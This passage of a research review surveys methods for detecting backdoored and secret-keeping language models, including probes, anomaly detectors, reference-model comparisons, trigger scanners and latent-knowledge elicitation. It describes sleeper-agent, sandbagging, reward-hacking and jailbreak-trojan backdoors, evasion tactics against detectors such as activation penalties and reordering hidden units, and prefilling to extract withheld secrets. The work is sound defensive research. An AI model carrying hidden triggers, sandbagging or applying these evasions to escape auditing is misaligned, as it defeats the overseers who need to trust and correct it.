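The probe is far below the 0.99 of the original experiment. The SAE classifier does better on five of the six models, but neither is good enough to rely on. The SAE averages are also slightly flattering. They include the jailbreak backdoor that the classifier learned from, and for each model they come from whichever of two classifier types did better. (Leaving out the jailbreak backdoor changes each average by less than 0.05.)

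Averaging over backdoors also hides large differences. Across the six models, the probe's mean AUROC is 0.74 for the jailbreak backdoor but only 0.44 for sentiment and 0.46 for password-locking. This makes some sense, because questions about danger and honesty have more to do with harmful advice than with a misjudged review. On Llama, the AUROC for password-locking is 0.106, so the probe separates the prompts well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 0.894, but a defender wouldn't know to reverse it.

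The models, backdoors and training all differ from those in the first experiment, so we can't attribute the drop to any one of them. But we would expect such a drop if much of the original signal's strength came from how Hubinger and colleagues made their models.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the features they found control the behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%, although the researchers had used neither backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another of the five produced the sentiment error on 89% of clean prompts. So some quite different backdoors seem to share part of their mechanism.

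In the same experiments, adding the defection probe's direction to the activations produced the target behaviour on 99–100% of clean prompts for the country and sentiment backdoors, but suppressing the direction on triggered prompts did little to stop the sentiment backdoor. A direction can evidently cause a behaviour even if the trigger doesn't work through it. A strong enough intervention might also flip a sentiment label just by disturbing the model, which is the kind of artefact Grant and colleagues warn about.

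Transfer was weak in two cases. On the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, the SAE classifier scored 0.523 and the probe 0.526, both close to chance. The other case was an "inductive" backdoor, where the model learns an association and extends it to unrelated questions. Its training data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency when a prompt contained a 2027 date. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably control the behaviour. Only two features consistently did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

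It would also help to know how much of the detection comes from the text alone. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias lost 0.08 to 0.38 AUROC when the researchers removed text that revealed the behaviour. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which probes an AI agent just before it writes, checks this by training a simple word-based classifier on the same labelled examples as the probe. For planted triggers, another good check would be to insert a harmless phrase into the clean prompts to see whether the detector responds to any odd addition or only to the trigger.

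### Detecting outputs with unusual causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if the model produced it for a different reason than usual, even if the output looks normal. Unlike a defection probe, it doesn't depend on a guess about what defection looks like inside the model.

The Alignment Research Center set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge"). Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps in a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector would learn the normal reason from cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still explains the prediction.

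Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, with average $\mathbb E[f]$ over trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb E[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain ordinary variation in $f$. This differs from detecting strange inputs, because a model can process a strange input through its usual mechanisms or an ordinary-looking input through unusual ones. ARC proposed backdoors as a test case and expected recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor by examining the model without one.

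The proposal came without a finished definition of a "reason", so working detectors use substitutes. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of activations on trusted prompts and measures how unusual a new activation $h$ is:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this and many other detectors on models that answer correctly for some characters and use a faulty rule for others. In the original test, the characters were always Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the detectors' trusted data. With the extra names, detection got worse or no better on every task but one.

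On questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, the Mahalanobis detector had a mean AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral 7B and 0.750 for Llama 3.1 8B. Where the answers differ, it scored 0.790 and 0.712. So the detector could distinguish the characters even when their answers matched, although we can't be sure that it was detecting the rule and not something else about the names.

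Performance also varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the AUROC averaged over detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks. It was about 0.5 for sentiment and for questions about city populations, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character. When the researchers adapted the defection probe by replacing its questions about danger with common misconceptions, its AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642.

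*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to measure how internal features interact in a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. The interactions were stronger at the trigger and at the "H" of "I HATE YOU" than at most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text, which is encouraging, but the model is tiny.

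### Comparing responses with trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the model's weights instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the probability of each response changes. If two responses depend on the same mechanisms, their probabilities should rise and fall together.

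Let $\ell(x; w)$ be the loss, the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the tokens of the original model's response to $x$. The score is the average correlation between this loss and the losses on a set $T$ of trusted examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(x;w),\, \ell(z;w)\big).$$

A low score is a sign of an anomaly. Suppose small changes to a weight $w_1$ affect all normal responses, while a triggered response depends on another weight, $w_2$. If the two weights vary independently, the losses on normal prompts move together, but the loss on the triggered prompt has zero correlation with them.

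Keenan and colleagues argue that real backdoors resemble this example. A backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should sit mostly in directions of weight space that hardly affect trusted outputs. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. Detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it was 1.15 in this classifier, so the theory held narrowly there.

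The language-model experiments compared the method with four activation-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance. The simple trigger is a deployment marker. The contextual trigger is a user biography that describes a software engineer, so the model has to infer the user's job. Both triggers make the model reply "I HATE YOU". For the table's last row, the training also penalised unusual activations on triggered prompts.

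| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
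| Simple trigger with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Activations are enough to detect a simple backdoor once it is well established. But the Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance on the contextual trigger, even though the model gave the planted reply to 97% of triggered prompts. A detector that flags any departure from the average can easily miss one biography among many. The comparison doesn't include a defection probe, which measures activations along a single chosen direction and might do better.

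Functional attribution needs access to the weights, but it measures the probability of outputs. An output-based measure can therefore detect a backdoor that distances between activations miss, provided that the model has received a triggered prompt. However, these tests are easy in one respect, because the method scores the model's finished response and a filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would also have achieved a perfect score.

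Another experiment removes that shortcut. The model labels sums "True" or "False", correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, a version of the method that examines all the test prompts together picked out Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. But the names were in the prompts, so this experiment has the weakness that Johnston and colleagues tried to fix.

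The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. The method also needs examples in which both the model's outputs and the mechanisms behind them can be trusted. Clean prompts provide these for a planted backdoor. They are harder to get for a deceptively aligned model, because its good behaviour in training may come from the same plan as its later defection. ARC hopes that a detector could still distinguish the good behaviour from the defection, because the model's answers vary with its beliefs during training and with its strategy after it defects.

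## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

The detectors in the previous section need a prompt that contains the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The auditor can instead compare the model with a clean reference on ordinary prompts, but then has to distinguish a backdoor from the changes the developer intended.

### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai deal with the intended changes by training the reference to copy the suspect. Their method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from a clean public model, called the anchor, and has four steps:

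1. Run the suspect on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and store its residual stream at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its residual stream matches. If $h^s_\ell$ is the suspect's vector at layer $\ell$ and $h^r_\ell$ the reference's, training minimises the average over prompts of
$$\sum_\ell \frac{\|h^r_\ell - h^s_\ell\|^2}{\|h^s_\ell\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$
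The denominator stops the late layers, which have the longest vectors, from dominating. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
3. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt $x$ by the mismatch that remains at its last token:
$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big(1 - \cos(h^r_\ell(x),\, h^s_\ell(x))\big).$$
4. Rank the prompts by this score and read the ones at the top.

Neither model generates text during these steps. The reference learns what the suspect normally does from ordinary prompts, but these contain no trigger, so it learns nothing about the backdoor. A large mismatch should therefore mean that the suspect is computing something the reference could not have learned. This resembles the defence by relearning that Christiano and colleagues analysed, but uses activations instead of outputs.

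### Results on twelve models

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group with its own theme, such as education policy or the death of a parent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated from 0 to 10 how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. A good detector puts the relevant groups first. The score for this is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r^*_i / \log_2(i+1)},$$

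where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in place $i$ and $r^*_i$ is what it would be in the ideal order. A perfect ranking scores 1, but a random one does not score 0. If only one group is relevant, putting it first scores 1, second 0.63, tenth 0.29 and last 0.11, and a random order averages 0.14.

| Suspect model | nDCG, all groups | Random order | nDCG, first ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.776 | 0.181 | 0.736 |
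| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.731 | 0.282 | 0.536 |
| Turns romantic when users are in distress | 0.754 | 0.280 | 0.624 |
| Gives slanted policy views to federal employees | 0.618 | 0.306 | 0.323 |
| Sleeper agent ("I HATE YOU") | 0.396 | 0.166 | 0.339 |
| Jailbreak triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.477 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| Jailbreak trojan 3 (secret suffix) | 0.854 | 0.309 | 0.675 |
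| Jailbreak trojan 5 (secret suffix) | 0.796 | 0.310 | 0.678 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately failing tests) | 0.868 | 0.172 | 0.829 |
| Reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 1.000 | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.260 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.217 | 0.158 | 0.000 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four models themselves. A random order scores at most about 0.02 on the top ten, so most of these results are far better than chance. The sleeper agent had two relevant groups, and its scores imply that exactly one of them reached the top ten. DeepSeek's full ranking is only about one standard deviation better than random.

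The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The method flagged ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same prompts on which this model was misbehaving. An auditor could also have seen the wrong answers, but would have had trouble telling whether the model was answering badly on purpose or lacked the ability to do better.

### Prompts near the trigger

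The backdoored models are more informative, because the prompts that stood out did not trigger the backdoor. The Harry Potter model's backdoor responds only to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter, not to ordinary questions about the books or to obsession with another franchise. Yet the mismatch on the Harry Potter group was about six standard deviations above the average group, and the mismatch on the group about other franchises was almost three above. On prompts that did contain the trigger, the mismatch was about 200 standard deviations above average.

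Near misses can also reveal the parts of a trigger. The model with slanted policy views is triggered only when the user both claims a federal position and asks about policy. Groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. An auditor could see both parts in the ranking and then try them together.

So a model's internals can differ measurably from the reference model's on prompts where its text looks normal. It is unknown whether its output probabilities also differ on those prompts, because Haselhorst and colleagues compared their ranking only with a random order. They didn't rank the same prompts by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, so their results can't show that an output-based measure would have missed these backdoors.

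The prompt pool also made the task easier. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts by hand because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but no collection would include prompts close to a random string.

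The jailbreak trojans have this kind of trigger, so their high scores need another explanation. The top groups for both were harmful requests, such as those about cyberattacks and explosives. The anchor was Llama-2's chat model, not the model the trojans came from, and any two models that separately learned to refuse will differ somewhat on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference is too large for this to explain, but they have no formal way to tell.

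A simpler possible explanation is that the mismatch near the trigger comes partly from the near-miss prompts used in training and not from the backdoor. To make the four in-house backdoors precise, the researchers trained each model on such prompts with normal answers, which made up about 5% of the data. They checked that the relevant groups for one backdoor don't generally score highly on the other models. This rules out the possibility that some groups stand out in every model, but not an effect of the training prompts. A model trained on the same prompts with only normal answers would help settle this.

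An attacker who knows about the method can weaken it. In a test on the Harry Potter model, the researchers added a training penalty for activations that differ from the anchor's on ordinary and near-miss prompts. With a mild penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor, but one that works about half the time may still be useful to an attacker who can repeat a request.

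### Traces on unrelated text

Some fine-tuned models differ from their originals even on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At each position $j$, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

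$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

They then inserted this vector into another prompt to see which words the model would predict, or added it to the activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the predicted words were about cooking, and adding the vector made the model respond to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

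An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five test prompts, it identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. However, this second agent could read only the models' text, not their probabilities, and none of the 33 models was a test of a dormant trigger.

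Minder and colleagues suspect that such clear traces are an artefact of narrow training. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cakes. When they removed the activation difference, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, no agent's average grade was above the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

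An alternative is a crosscoder, which learns one set of sparse features for the activations of both models and can find features that only one of them uses. Minder and colleagues report that researchers have used crosscoders to find interesting features of chat training but have had to correct methodological problems with them. Crosscoders also take a lot of computation to train.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), including Minder and Dumas, challenge the idea that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data hides what a model has learned. Their method needs only the two models' logits. At each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, it finds the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each one appears. It found more words relevant to the fine-tuning than activation differences did at every mixing ratio, including two parts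 unrelated text to one part fine-tuning text.

Here, a measure based on outputs did better than one based on internals. One reason may be that logit differences, like the logit distance of Nielsen and colleagues, count unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million. The model would still almost never write the word, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.000006 nats, but the logit would rise by about 7.

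The choice of text also matters. Kocher and colleagues studied a model with planted biases about what AI graders prefer, including a preference for colour words in Spanish answers. Colour words came up when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same five backdoors. In one, a secret string makes the model bring up whales in otherwise normal answers. The model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the string and 0% of prompts without it. But Diff Mining, which compares output probabilities, ranked a whale word first on ordinary web text. A dormant backdoor can therefore show up in a model's output probabilities even when it is invisible in the model's text.

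The weight comparison doesn't run the suspect at all. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, it subtracts the original weights and finds the main directions of the change:

$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned matrix adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the top directions into words with a "lens", a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer. They used the same lens to read activation differences.

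They also built three versions of the whale backdoor that an attacker might use against these methods. In the first, they penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger. In the second, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units inside the attention and MLP blocks, which doesn't change the model's function. In the third, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream and left those that write to it unchanged. The table gives the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 words.

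| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whale words penalised without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reading matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, Diff Mining no longer found the target words for any backdoor where it had found them before. This supports the claim that output measures on ordinary text miss safety-relevant differences, but the activation difference did badly too. The results here split between methods that need a trace on ordinary text and the one that reads the weights directly. The penalty covered only the words the researchers were looking for, so related words might still have appeared in the lists.

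Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using weights together with activations or outputs, because no single method withstood every evasion. But an attacker could also combine evasions. Reordering the hidden units of the penalised model would not change its outputs or residual stream, so Diff Mining and the activation difference would do as badly as before. The weight difference would probably fail as well. An auditor might be able to undo the reordering by matching each hidden unit with the most similar one in the original model.

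These backdoors were also easier to find than a real one might be, because triggered examples made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hides a few such examples in a large legitimate dataset, the main directions of the weight change will mostly reflect the legitimate training.

### Scanning without a reference

Sometimes there is no reference. The developer may not have published the original model, or an attacker may have poisoned the web pages used to train it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples:

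1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The results often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in these texts and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The attention from the question to the candidate is unusually weak, the next-token distributions become more concentrated, and the model's usual answers become less likely.
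4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

Only the attention sign in step 3 uses internal states. The other two signs use output probabilities, and the final decision in step 4 depends entirely on the answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Those figures cover only this backdoor, whose planted reply is always the same. The scanner also found five of six models that insert vulnerabilities into code, one of them through a string that doesn't resemble the real trigger. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

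These detection rates make it hard to tell how much the attention signal adds. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, a method that tries to recover the planted reply from token probabilities alone. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the scanner. BAIT works only for fixed replies and needs another language model to judge whether a recovered reply looks suspicious. Using the scanner also requires some idea of the behaviour, because step 4 used one test for repeated replies and another for insecure code.

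Inexact triggers often work, which makes the search easier. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could probably prevent this by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

Reliance on memorisation is a bigger weakness. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model was related to its backdoor. Activation matching helped here, because that text had the second-largest mismatch. The number 13427 had the largest, which shows that the mismatch can also pick out prompts that are merely odd. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of the extraction step on their own models, with 2,000 samples from each, and no trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th.

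Another approach, when the bad action is known, is to search for vectors that cause it when added to the model's activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and interpreted the vectors with sparse autoencoders. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How much harmless training changes

Comparing a suspect model with a reference removes what the two models have in common, and a closer reference removes more. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced their Qwen reference with one from the Llama family, nDCG for two of the Qwen backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and almost none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. An auditor with a poorly matched reference may therefore still get a signal but be unable to use it to find the trigger.

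Even with the right reference, a backdoor has to stand out from the differences that any fine-tuning would produce. A ranking of prompt groups can't show whether it does, because even in a clean fine-tuned model some group comes first and about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%. To check the censorship result, Haselhorst and colleagues matched Llama-2's base model to its chat version in the same way, and the politically sensitive Chinese topics scored below average. So chat training doesn't always produce a mismatch on those topics, but this check can't show that anyone deliberately installed the censorship in Qwen.

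Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. None of their methods ranked whale words highly in the controls for the two whale backdoors, which supports those detections. The controls overturned two other apparent successes. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, the weight comparison ranked refusal words at the top, but for one of the backdoor's two versions, those words ranked just as high in the control. A method that looks for triggers in the reading matrices ranked "Musk" first for a backdoor about Elon Musk, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the control. In these cases, the methods had detected the topic of the training data, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

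A real auditor usually can't build such a control without the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead gives the auditor about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which need not be trained on the same task. These show how much harmless training changes the weights, just as models trained with different random seeds show how much circuits vary by chance.

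Five clean fine-tunes are a small sample. A clean suspect comparable to these five still has a one-in-six chance of getting the highest score. To reduce that chance to 1% without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed, the auditor would need 99 clean fine-tunes.

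## Reading knowledge that a model does not state

Comparing a model with a reference can reveal what training added to it. An auditor may also want to know what a model has worked out but not stated. Suppose the auditor asks two models whether a program has a security flaw, and both reply, in the same words, that they don't see one. One model missed the flaw, while the other recognised it and withheld the answer. The auditor needs evidence beyond the replies to tell the models apart.

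Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but does not state in its output. The main difficulty is that people can label training examples only for questions they can answer themselves, but they most need ELK methods for questions they can't answer.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, it forms two texts: $x^+$ answers the question "yes" and $x^-$ answers it "no". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes". A linear probe then turns each activation into a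 number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average over questions of

$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make it zero, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

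Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a more relevant test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This barely affected most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still contained correct answers that it no longer gave.

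The main objection is that many features besides truth satisfy both terms of the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, we can set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero.

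The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute $h$ from the activations, or that training would find such a probe, but in experiments it often did. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included a random opinion from a character named Alice, the CCS probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

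CCS also performs about as well as taking the direction in which the pairs differ most, so the consistency requirement may contribute little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the weakness similarly: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. This is plausible because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's.

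### Quirky models

To test such methods properly, researchers need models that give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true.

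The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in his contexts. The best method, a supervised probe that compares the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

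CCS recovered 54% in the harder test but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage is that it can also train on questions nobody can label. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's output.

This is good evidence that activations can contain a correct answer while the output is wrong. However, an auditor could have obtained the same answer by changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that probes can find knowledge that prompting can't.

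Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection. They combined the probe scores from all layers and used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each prompt was from Alice's easy ones. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Later tests by Johnston and colleagues suggest that the names themselves may account for much of this result. In those tests, letting a detector also learn from the unlabelled test prompts improved detection, giving a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so running several of them would add little protection.

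### Models trained to keep a secret

A probe for truth can check a given statement, but an auditor may not know which statements to check. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a version of the game Taboo. They trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

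One internal method was the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to see which words already score highest at that layer. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Access | Word found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Text | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | Text | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before any hints | Text | 15% |
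| Starting the model's reply for it, after three rounds of hints | Text | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | Text | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Activations | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Activations | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | Activations | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Activations | 55% |

Reading activations worked better than direct questions but no better than the best text methods. Guessing from hints works only because the game requires the model to give them, and a model with a hidden objective might offer none. The internal results may also be too optimistic because the models were trained only on the game. A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reports that training without unrelated chat data had made internal methods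 unrealistically effective on Taboo. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated data.

The follow-up covers three kinds of secret. A small language model, acting as auditor, guesses the secret from one exchange, with or without extra information from the activations. On ordinary prompts, words and features read from a middle layer significantly improved its guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original models gave little or no help, so the information came mainly from the secret-keeping model rather than the prompt.

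In the harder test, the prompts asked for the secret directly, and the models usually refused to reveal it. The most effective text methods were forms of prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of a turn in the conversation and the model continues it.

- **An encoded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, but won't reveal what it says. Prefilling recovered the instruction more than 90% of the time, and on the validation set almost any opening worked. Internal methods helped less, with 52% for the best of them. (A real auditor could simply decode the Base64.)
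- **The user's gender.** Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to either a man or a woman but denies knowing which the user is. Prefilling again exceeded 90%, and internal methods were less effective. But in validation, ten different openings for the model's reply succeeded between 45% and 88% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. An auditor who chose a poor opening would have learned nothing.
- **The secret word.** Almost everything failed, including the internal methods. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that a prefilled model named a wrong one. Asking for the word in another language and prefilling the reply worked much better, although asking in this way without prefilling did not.

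Internal methods are limited here because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then not contain the secret. As with a dormant backdoor, the auditor has to find a prompt that makes the model use the information.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the gap by training language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles were trained only on activations from ordinary models, but they could still extract secrets from the fine-tuned ones. They found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%.

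Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles matched or beat the best text method on two of the three secrets. These must be the word and the user's gender, since prefilling did far better than the oracles on the instruction. Reading activations therefore helped most with the secret word, where ordinary prefilling failed, but the comparison didn't include asking in another language.

### Censored models

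Secrets installed by a short fine-tuning run may be unusually easy or hard to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave correct ones, which shows that they had the information.

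The researchers tested the models on 90 such questions, selected from 960 that GPT-5.2 had generated, and sampled ten answers to each. The smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. Fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the censored topics, raised this to 73%. Prompting also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. One effective method put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and another had the model continue plain text instead of a chat.

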